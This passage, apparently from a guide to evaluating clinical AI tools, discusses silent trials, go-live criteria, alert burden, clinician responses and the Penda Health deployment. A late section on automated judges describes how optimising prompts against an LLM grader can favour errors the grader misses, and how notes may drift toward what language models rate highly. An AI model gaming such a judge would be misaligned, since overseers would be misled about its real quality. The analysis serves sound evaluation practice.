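Choosing the wrong deadline can make a tool look faster than it is. EAGLE's median result was ready in 44 minutes, about two days before that of the rapid genetic test. But EAGLE is meant to save the tissue that the rapid test would use, so its result has to arrive before a technician starts preparing the sample. Half of the results took longer than 44 minutes, and the study would be more useful to other hospitals if it reported how many arrived in time.

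### A language model on routine notes

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, tested a language model that looks for side effects of cancer immunotherapy, which can make the immune system attack healthy organs. Doctors often record these side effects only in their notes, so finding them takes staff a lot of time. The system, built on GPT-4.1-mini, checks each note for six such conditions, including inflammation of the lungs, liver and heart. It also extracts how severe the condition is, whether the doctor attributes it to the immunotherapy, and how certain the doctor is. The researchers ran the system silently on 884 notes from May to July 2025 and compared its answers with human review.

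They report the F1 score, which combines PPV and sensitivity in one number:

F1 = 2 × correct flags ÷ (2 × correct flags + false alarms + missed cases)

On 263 older notes, the system had an F1 of 0.92 for detecting a current condition. Its overall F1 in the silent run was 0.76, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the second pools results for severity, certainty and whether the doctor attributed the condition to the immunotherapy. The F1 for attribution alone, a closer comparison, fell from about 0.93 to 0.77. The system's severity grades matched the human reviewers' on 62% of notes.

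Gallifant and colleagues attribute the fall to changes in how doctors write and in the mix of patients. Some of it could also be because F1 depends on how common the condition is. A tool with 95% sensitivity and specificity has an F1 of 0.95 when half the notes mention the condition and 0.79 when a tenth do. If the condition was more common in the older notes than in the routine ones, the score would have dropped even if the system worked exactly as before. Reporting sensitivity and specificity for both periods would show whether the system still worked as before.

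The results for lung inflammation suggest that the prompts may also have fitted the older notes too closely. The researchers had refined the prompts on 26 notes about this condition. In the older notes, it shared the highest detection score of the six conditions, at 0.96, but in the silent run it had the lowest overall score, at 0.71. This is only a hint, because the two scores are different measures.

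Running a simple alternative on the same notes, such as the researchers' list of 779 search terms, would help to separate these explanations. That list detected conditions in the older notes about as well as some of the language models did. If both the list and the language model do worse on the live notes, the notes have probably changed, but if only the language model does, the cause is more likely to be the prompts or the model.

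### Runs in which the model held up

EAGLE's AUROC for lung tumour samples was 0.896 on the slides used to set the cut-offs and 0.890 on the 197 samples of the silent trial. The table compares the expected results with those of the silent trial for three pairs of cut-offs. When EAGLE's score falls outside a pair, it replaces the rapid test. Negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct.

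| Cut-offs | Rapid tests saved: expected, found | PPV: expected, found | Negative predictive value: expected, found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 25%, 18% | 99%, 100% | 95%, 97% |
| Middle | 39%, 37% | 98%, 98% | 95%, 97% |
| Loosest | 43%, 43% | 98%, 98% | 95%, 96% |

The rapid test alone had a positive predictive value of 99% and a negative predictive value of 95% at the same hospital, so the AI-assisted workflow was about as accurate while using fewer tests. The strictest cut-offs saved fewer tests than planned, but with only 197 samples this could be partly chance.

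The team made several choices that favoured a good result. After the tool performed weakly on cancer that had spread, the team judged it only on samples from the original tumour, which made up 197 of the 315 slides processed during the trial. The team had also trained the model on thousands of slides from the same hospital and set the cut-offs on the same kind of slide that the live system would use. These are good practices, but they mean that the 0.890 applies to one kind of sample at the hospital where the model was built.

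An outside test gives a better idea of what another hospital could expect. *Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction* tested EAGLE on past slides from 1,759 patients at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston and found an AUROC of 0.83. About 60% of the samples came from the original tumour, so the fairer comparison is with EAGLE's AUROC on all samples at its home hospital, which was only slightly higher at around 0.85. A second model, DeepGEM, nearly matched EAGLE on a public set of slides, with an AUROC of 0.88 compared with 0.89, but reached only 0.68 at Dana-Farber.

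*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a sepsis tool at the University of California San Diego whose performance also held up on later patients. When the tool's ordinary risk score is close to the cut-off, a language model reads the notes for signs of sepsis or of conditions that resemble it. Sensitivity was 72% on past emergency visits and 71% on 754 later ones, while the PPV rose from 53% to 58%. The two periods were only a few months apart, though, and the later one had 139 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity could be off by about eight points in either direction. The live system was also designed to alert nurses, which makes the result weaker evidence than a fully silent run.

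### Which runs reach print

Published silent trials probably look more successful than silent trials as a whole. No one appears to have measured this directly, and the nearest evidence comes from randomised trials, a later stage of testing. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues) found that 70 of 86 trials (81%) reported a positive result on their main measure. Some of that may reflect good tools, since weak ones should fail before anyone randomises patients, but researchers and journals also tend to prefer positive results.

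The pressure against publishing failures could be stronger for silent trials, because a hospital loses little by stopping a weak model at this stage and has no obvious reason to write a paper about it. The failures that are published may also be unrepresentative. The SickKids team reported both a dramatic collapse in its model's performance and the fix. A model whose AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.72 for unknown reasons would make a much less interesting paper, but it may be a more common result.

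Researchers can also make a fall in performance hard to see without hiding any data. The Great Ormond Street paper gives all the necessary numbers but describes a ten-point drop as consistent. Others change the measure between stages, as in the immunotherapy study. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*, which covers tools that predict deterioration in adult inpatients, found only two groups that had reported the same measures before and after putting the tool into use. The silent evaluations in that review lasted from two weeks to ten months and averaged 4.4 months. Two weeks is long enough to find a broken image format but far too short to detect seasonal drift.

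The published studies also cover few settings. El Arab and colleagues found only 18 studies of any kind that examined clinical AI after development, and the direct evidence from live use came mostly from radiology and high-income countries. They searched only peer-reviewed papers in English, so they would have missed internal hospital reports, which probably contain the results of many failed runs.

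A hospital can help counter selective reporting by registering its silent trial before the first patient, naming the main measure and the result that would count as failure, and publishing a short report whatever happens. When it reads someone else's trial, it should check for results on the same measure, at the same cut-off, for both past and live patients. If a vendor can show only successful runs, the hospital should ask how many other runs there were.

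## Deciding whether to go live and how to start

A ten-point fall in accuracy can be described as "consistent" with earlier results if nobody has said beforehand how large a fall counts as failure. A hospital avoids this by writing its go-live requirements into the protocol before the silent run begins. In *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems*, Xu, Bao and colleagues (2026) propose a software layer that controls when clinical AI tools may run, and argue that a successful silent run does not by itself justify switching a tool on. In their scheme, each step towards live use needs acceptance criteria fixed in advance, named clinical and technical owners, a procedure for switching back, and a record of unresolved risks.

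### Applying the requirements

In an invented example, a silent run covers 10,000 patients, 175 of whom have the condition. The tool flags 1,120 patients, 140 of them correctly. The team counts late and missing scores as unflagged.

| Requirement, written before the run | Result (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence limit on sensitivity of at least 70% | 80% (73% to 85%) | Met |
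| No more than eight alerts a day on average | 6.7 | Met |
| A score before the decision for at least 95% of eligible patients | 93% | Not met |
| Sensitivity of at least 60% in patients under 80 | 84% (77% to 90%) | Met |
| Sensitivity of at least 60% in patients aged 80 and over | 65% (49% to 78%) | Inconclusive |
| No serious miss that reviewers cannot explain | 1 of the 35 misses | Not met |

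The thresholds should be based on how well the ward's staff already perform and how much time they have. In this example, staff recognised 60% of the patients without help, so the team wanted a tool that was clearly better than that. The nurse who would answer the alerts needs 15 minutes for each and can spare two hours a day, which is enough for eight alerts a day.

This hospital should not go live yet, although the tool passed on accuracy. The timing problem is in the data feed, so engineers can fix it without changing the model. Another two weeks of silent running would give 840 patients. If 97% of them had a score in time, the interval would run from about 96% to 98%, which would settle the timing question.

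The unexplained miss could take longer to resolve. A tool with 80% sensitivity will miss some patients, so requiring no misses would rule out every tool. Reviewers read each missed patient's record and look for a cause. A blood result that arrived after the decision would explain a miss, but if a very ill patient had complete data and still scored near zero, the cause is unknown and the same error could recur. If the reviewers find that a laboratory had switched units, the team can correct the conversion and rescore the stored inputs.

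Only 40 of the older patients had the condition, so a longer run would take years to settle the question. The protocol should state in advance how to handle a group with inconclusive results. If the tool only adds alerts to ordinary care, the hospital can reasonably include these patients at go-live and keep counting cases. If a low score would mean cancelling a test, the hospital should keep these patients' scores hidden from staff.

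### Eight alerts for each true case

The tool's PPV is 140 ÷ 1,120 = 12.5%, so one alert in eight is for a patient who has the condition. At 60 patients a day, the ward would get an average of about seven alerts a day, of which fewer than one would be correct. If patients arrive at random, about one day in 12 will bring 11 alerts or more.

Many of the correct alerts would also give staff information they already have. If staff had recognised 95 of the 140 patients without help, only the tool would have found the other 45.

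1,120 alerts ÷ 45 patients = 25 alerts for each patient whom staff had missed

At 15 minutes an alert, nurses would spend about six hours on each of these patients. That is worthwhile if the condition is sepsis and the patient would otherwise have gone untreated overnight, but not if staff would have found the problem on the next morning's round.

Silencing alerts about the 95 patients whom staff had already recognised would still leave 1,025 alerts, nearly all for patients without the condition. The PPV would fall to about 4%, even though the ward would lose no useful alerts.

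A tool can also overload the services that have to respond to it. In *In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Dorosan, Chen and colleagues review studies that simulate a whole care pathway on a computer before anyone uses the tool. They point out that a threshold may trigger more interventions than a hospital can deliver, and that a good risk model may save nobody if there are no free intensive care beds. Fewer than 3% of at least 886 studies of decision-support tools over three decades had used such a simulation.

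The silent run's log already contains the time of every alert, so the team can easily replay a month of alerts against the staff roster. If four alerts arrive together at 02:00 and the one nurse on duty spends 15 minutes on each, the fourth patient waits 45 minutes. The team may then think it worthwhile to move the cut-off or add a second responder at night.

### What staff will do with the output

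Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) point out in *High Time for Pathology AI* that a silent run cannot show whether the tool will reduce workload or reporting time, change decisions or improve outcomes.

The example shows how much depends on those missing facts. Staff found 105 of the 175 patients, of whom the tool missed 10. The tool found 45 whom staff missed. If staff act on a share *a* of those 45 alerts, and are falsely reassured by the lack of an alert in a share *d* of those 10 patients, then:

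patients found after go-live = 105 + 45 × *a* − 10 × *d*

| Staff act on useful alerts (*a*) | Staff trust a wrong silence (*d*) | Patients found |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 150 |
| 40% | 0% | 123 |
| 40% | 50% | 118 |
| 0% | 50% | 100 |

The silent run measures the 105, the 45 and the 10, but not *a* or *d*. In the last row, staff ignore the alerts but are reassured when there is no alert, and the hospital does worse than without the tool.

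**Staff may ignore good advice.** ReachMD reports on MARS-ED, a randomised trial at Maastricht University Medical Center+ in the Netherlands. Adults seen by internal medicine specialists in the emergency department received standard care with or without a machine-learning risk score called RISKINDEX. The score had an AUROC of 0.84 (0.78 to 0.90), accurate enough to pass many silent runs. Doctors changed the treatment plan for 1 of the 644 patients whose score they saw (the upper limit of the 95% interval is below 1%). Admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar in the two groups.

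The doctors saw the score only after they had assessed the patient and made a preliminary plan. This order keeps their judgement independent of the tool, but it probably also gives the tool less chance to influence them. A hospital that wants doctors to form their own judgement and also to act on the score may have to accept somewhat less of both.

**Staff may follow bad advice.** *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 at Penda Health, the Nairobi clinic chain whose hidden-output arm was described earlier. Clinicians then had an earlier version of Penda's tool and pressed a button to get advice. Trained physicians judged the advice actively harmful in 115 visits (7.8%). Clinicians appeared to adopt the harmful part fully in 25 of these visits and partly in 42, so at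 least some of it reached the final notes in 58% of the 115. Follow-up reviews found no resulting harm to patients.

Clinicians made no changes in response to the AI's advice in 62% of visits. The reviewers had concerns about the first version of the notes in 547 visits, and judged that the advice had removed or reduced a risk in only 118. The study had no comparison group, and reviewers inferred clinicians' thinking from the notes. Still, the pattern is worrying because it suggests that staff do not reliably follow good advice and ignore bad advice.

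Experience gives clinicians only limited protection against wrong AI suggestions. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a mammography study in which incorrect suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy. In the Chinese study of throat disease, specialists also became less accurate when the AI was wrong. Studies of this kind measure how much damage a wrong suggestion does, but they tend to include many more wrong suggestions than a working tool would produce. Estimating the overall harm also requires knowing how often the tool is wrong, which the silent run measures.

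A hospital can run a small version itself before go-live. It might give staff 40 old cases, with the tool's real output on 30 and deliberately wrong output on 10, and compare their accuracy on those 10 with that of colleagues who see no output. Deliberately wrong output should not be used in the care of live patients.

**Staff may slow down.** At Penda, clinicians with the later version of the tool spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit, compared with 13.0 for those without it. Yousef and colleagues describe a study in which three pathologists checked 167 slides for breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, taking 58 seconds per slide with AI help and 129 without. Yousef and colleagues caution that this does not establish a saving in total reporting time, because checking the AI's findings and dealing with false alarms can take up the time saved.

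**Staff may lose interest.** *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine* (Souaid, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed doctors in a division of the Mayo Clinic at the start and end of a two-month pilot. In each survey, about 90% of respondents reported using the model, but the median fell from 2.0 to 1.5 prompts per working day. The upper quartile fell from 6.3 to 2.0, so the heaviest users cut back most. Use shifted mainly from clinical reasoning and administrative tasks to documents, summaries and research. The response rate also fell, from 71% to 49%, and doctors who had given up on the model may have been less likely to answer, a bias that usage logs would have avoided.

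*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a study of emergency and intensive care clinicians at Emory Healthcare, attributes the poor adoption of many AI decision support tools to lack of trust, disrupted workflow and alert fatigue. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a more encouraging study of a triage tool in live use, in which nurses became better at identifying patients who needed critical care and patients moved through the department faster.

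### Penda Health's launch

Penda's staff audited 100 randomly chosen answers from the earlier version and found none unsafe, but Agweyu and colleagues later found harmful advice in 7.8% of visits with that version. If the true rate had been 7.8% by the audit's standard, the chance of finding no case among the 99 usable answers would have been about 1 in 3,000. The two groups of reviewers were probably applying different standards or looking at different kinds of request. A hospital that requires "no serious error found" before go-live should therefore have outsiders do some of the reviewing.

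Before launching the new version, Penda's quality and IT teams tested it extensively, and as Korom and colleagues describe, they corrected several faults:

- The tool first ran when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had usually explained the plan and was reluctant to take it back, so Penda made it run when the clinician finished each field of the record.
- Dismissing one red alert set off another check, sometimes on a half-written note, and produced a chain of pop-ups.
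- The tool showed nothing when it had no concerns, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. Penda added a green tick.

The most damaging fault appeared only after launch. Penda's staff sat with clinicians in every clinic and saw that many were getting feedback too late to use. Response times rose sharply with the number of simultaneous requests, and testing by a small team had not revealed this. Engineers rewrote the code and brought the average response time below three seconds. A silent run in every clinic at once would have put the full load on the system and recorded the delay, so a hospital should end its silent run with at least a few days at full scale.

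Penda treated February 2025 as a settling-in month and used March and the first half of April as the main study period. By then it had also begun coaching clinicians, naming enthusiastic colleagues as champions, and telling each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved. The table shows how many fewer errors clinicians with the tool made, according to physicians who rated the notes.

| Type of error | First month | Main period |
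|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% fewer (5% to 27%) | 32% fewer (22% to 41%) |
| Choice of tests | 14% fewer (3% to 24%) | 10% fewer (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 6% fewer (6% more to 17% fewer) | 16% fewer (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 4% fewer (3% more to 11% fewer) | 13% fewer (7% to 18%) |

In the main period, the diagnostic error rate was about 29% with the tool and 35% without it. A hospital that had judged the tool on its first month would have seen no clear effect on diagnosis or treatment. The faster software and the coaching arrived at about the same time, so the study cannot show which mattered more.

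The raters judged the notes without seeing the patients. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end, so some of the improvement may be in what they recorded, especially for history-taking. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29).

The tool's effect on patients is unclear. Penda phoned patients eight days after the visit, and fewer than 40% answered. Among those who did, 3.8% of the group with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group (p = 0.23). Detecting a difference that small with 80% power would take about 24,000 answers in each group, and Penda had fewer than 8,000.

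Penda's review of 12 safety reports found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. But in three of the seven reports from clinicians with the tool, alerts had flagged the problem and the clinician did not see them or did not act. One concerned an infant with low oxygen who died during the first month, when red alerts did not reliably appear on the screen. A tool may be more dangerous than no tool if staff believe it is working but its alerts do not appear, so someone should check every day that alerts are reaching the screen.

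### Three ways to start

| Start | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Small group | Whether the tool works in practice and what irritates staff | Too few patients to measure benefit, and volunteers are usually keen |
| Stepped rollout | Change in care on each ward as the tool arrives | Other changes over the same months can confuse the result |
| Randomised display | Effect of showing the output on decisions and, if large enough, on patients | Needs many patients, and staff in the two groups may learn from each other |

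A small group is good for finding faults like Penda's pop-up chains, but it cannot show that the tool is safe. If the tool in the example went live on one ward with 12 patients a day for four weeks, it would raise about 38 alerts. Five would be correct, and one or two of those would concern a patient whom staff had missed. The team should therefore judge this stage on things it can measure in that time, such as whether staff open the alerts, how long they take to respond, and what they say when they override one.

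A team needs to know why staff use or ignore the tool, as well as how often they use it. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) studied the earlier version of Penda's tool in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, combining usage data from every consultation over eight months with information from 42 staff, including interviews. If logs show that use is falling on one ward, talking to staff there can reveal the reason, such as the tool repeatedly suggesting a drug the pharmacy doesn't stock.

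In a stepped rollout, every ward starts with the output hidden, and the hospital then switches the tool on in a few wards at a time. If the order is random, this is called a stepped-wedge design. A hospital with eight wards might switch on two each month, chosen at random, so that all eight have the tool after four months. Analysts can then compare wards with and without the tool in the same month, as well as each ward with its own past. A before-and-after comparison alone would attribute to the tool any improvement caused by the end of winter. The design suits a hospital that can train only two wards at a time. Because the schedule assumes that every ward will eventually get the tool, the rollout may continue when it should stop, so the protocol should include a decision before each step on whether to proceed.

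Randomising whether staff see the AI's output gives the clearest evidence of its effect. MARS-ED randomised patients, which gives the most units to compare, but a doctor who sees scores for some patients may start to think differently about the rest. The Penda study randomised clinicians, which reduces this problem but leaves far fewer independent units. Randomising wards reduces it further but needs more wards than most hospitals have.

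Most hospitals should begin with a small group for two to four weeks, fix the problems that appear, and then either randomise the wider launch or introduce it in steps. The analysis should keep the settling-in weeks separate, as Penda did. It should also cover more than accuracy. Xu and colleagues suggest measuring overrides, escalations, safety, workload and what patients report.

Whichever start it chooses, the hospital needs written conditions for switching back. For the example tool, they might be:

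- more than 12 alerts a day for three days running
- fewer than half of alerts opened within an hour
- fewer than 95% of patients scored in time over a week
- any serious harm in which staff followed wrong advice or relied on a missing alert

A named person on each shift should be able to switch the tool off without calling a meeting, and the team should rehearse this before launch. The hospital should keep storing every score after the display is turned off, because it will need the scores to find out what happened.

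### When an update needs a new silent run

Approval applies only to the version the hospital tested. Xu and colleagues argue that any change to a model, prompt, knowledge base or rule should create a new version, and that the hospital should identify what depends on it before release. The hospital doesn't need to repeat a seven-month study for each version. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest matching the evidence to the plausible harm, the number of patients and decisions affected, the degree of clinician oversight and how quickly the hospital could reverse the change.

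| Change | Reasonable check |
|---|---|
| New wording or position of an alert | No silent run, but watch staff use it, since they may respond differently |
| New scanner, record system upgrade or data feed | Old cases through the live route, then days or weeks of silent running |
| New cut-off for the same model | Stored scores first, then new patients, as for any tuned threshold |
| Retrained model, new vendor version or edited prompt | Silent run of the new version beside the current one |
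| New type of patient or new clinical use | Full silent run with its own requirements |

Running two versions side by side is efficient because they will usually agree. Staff still see the old version's output while the new one runs hidden on the same patients. If the versions differ on 3% of patients, two weeks at 60 patients a day will produce about 25 differences. That is enough to reveal a major fault, but detecting a modest loss of sensitivity takes months. A short run is usually enough for an update that changes almost no decisions.

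Verification bias can favour the old version in this comparison, because staff now see its alerts and test the patients it flags, but may never test patients flagged only by the new version. The team should send flags from both versions to the same reviewers, without saying which version raised them.

If a vendor updates its model every month, the hospital may have to retest it constantly. A contract that lets the hospital stay on a tested version for a fixed period can help. If the vendor refuses, the hospital should decide before buying whether it can keep up with the retesting.

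### Automated judges

A language model can write far more text than clinicians can check, so teams increasingly ask a second model, which Abou Mrad and colleagues call an AI judge, to grade the first against a written list of criteria. They argue that the judge does more than measure once a team uses its scores to make decisions. A team that tries ten prompts and launches the highest-scoring one has used the judge to shape the tool, and will have favoured prompts whose errors the judge overlooks.

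They give the example of software that writes up consultations and leaves out an instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the judge's criteria do not cover follow-up advice, the note passes. If the team then keeps the prompt with the best scores, such omissions may become more common while the scores improve.

The studies they cite suggest that this risk is real. Across eight judge designs, language models did little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed, although they detected added or altered facts well. In an audit of three commercial note-writing products, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors that it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. In another study, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points according to the judge, but it also cut correct diagnoses by 2 to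 58 points, depending on the model. A judge from a different model family measured a safety gain of only 13.1 points.

In Penda's data, the tool appeared more effective when GPT-4.1 rated the visits instead of physicians. The reduction in treatment errors rose from 13% to 22%, and in history-taking errors from 32% to 47%. One possible reason, which Korom and colleagues mention, is that the tool itself uses a language model to assess clinicians' notes. Clinicians may therefore have learned to write notes that language models rate highly. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians slightly more often than they agreed with each other, so agreement with physicians alone does not rule out this kind of bias.

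Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend testing any change prompted by a judge against the version it would replace, on cases not used in development. Clinicians who did not help choose the new version should compare the two without knowing which is which or how the judge scored them. Once the team uses the results to guide further edits, those cases are no longer independent and the team needs new ones.

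Clinicians should also read a random sample of the answers that the judge passed. If they read 100 out of 2,000 and find four with a dangerous omission, about 80 of the 2,000 probably have one, though the true number could be from about 20 to 200. The judge changes when its vendor updates the model behind it. To tell whether the tool or the judge has changed, the team can have the judge rescore a fixed set of old answers. If those scores move, the judge has changed.

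### The cost of waiting

Each week that a tool runs silently, patients miss any help it might give. The example run lasted 167 days, and the tool found 45 patients whom staff had missed. If staff had seen the alerts and acted on 40% of them, they would have found 18 more patients, about one every nine days. In Penda's hidden arm, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died, and the tool had logged several red alerts recommending closer examination of the heart and lungs. Korom and colleagues report that the alerts might have prevented the lapse in care if the clinician had seen and followed them.

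This argument assumes that the tool would have saved 18 patients in five and a half months, but for most products nobody has tested whether they help patients. In the count described earlier, Abulibdeh and colleagues found that only three of 1,357 authorised devices had been evaluated on outcomes that matter to patients. HealthDay (2026) reports from the same research that only 0.9% of the devices had posted trial results, and that 62% of the devices with any identified study had observational designs with small groups of similar patients. In MARS-ED, a score with good accuracy led doctors to change only one patient's treatment.

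A hidden output can't improve anyone's outcome, so the shortage of outcome evidence is a weak reason for a long silent run. It is a reason to randomise which staff see the output afterwards. A team should run silently for as long as it needs to check the pipeline and measure sensitivity to the precision it fixed in advance, with an unblinding rule to catch the most urgent misses. Once the tool meets its requirements, the hospital will learn more by showing the output to a randomly chosen half of the staff than by extending the silent run, and some patients can start to benefit.
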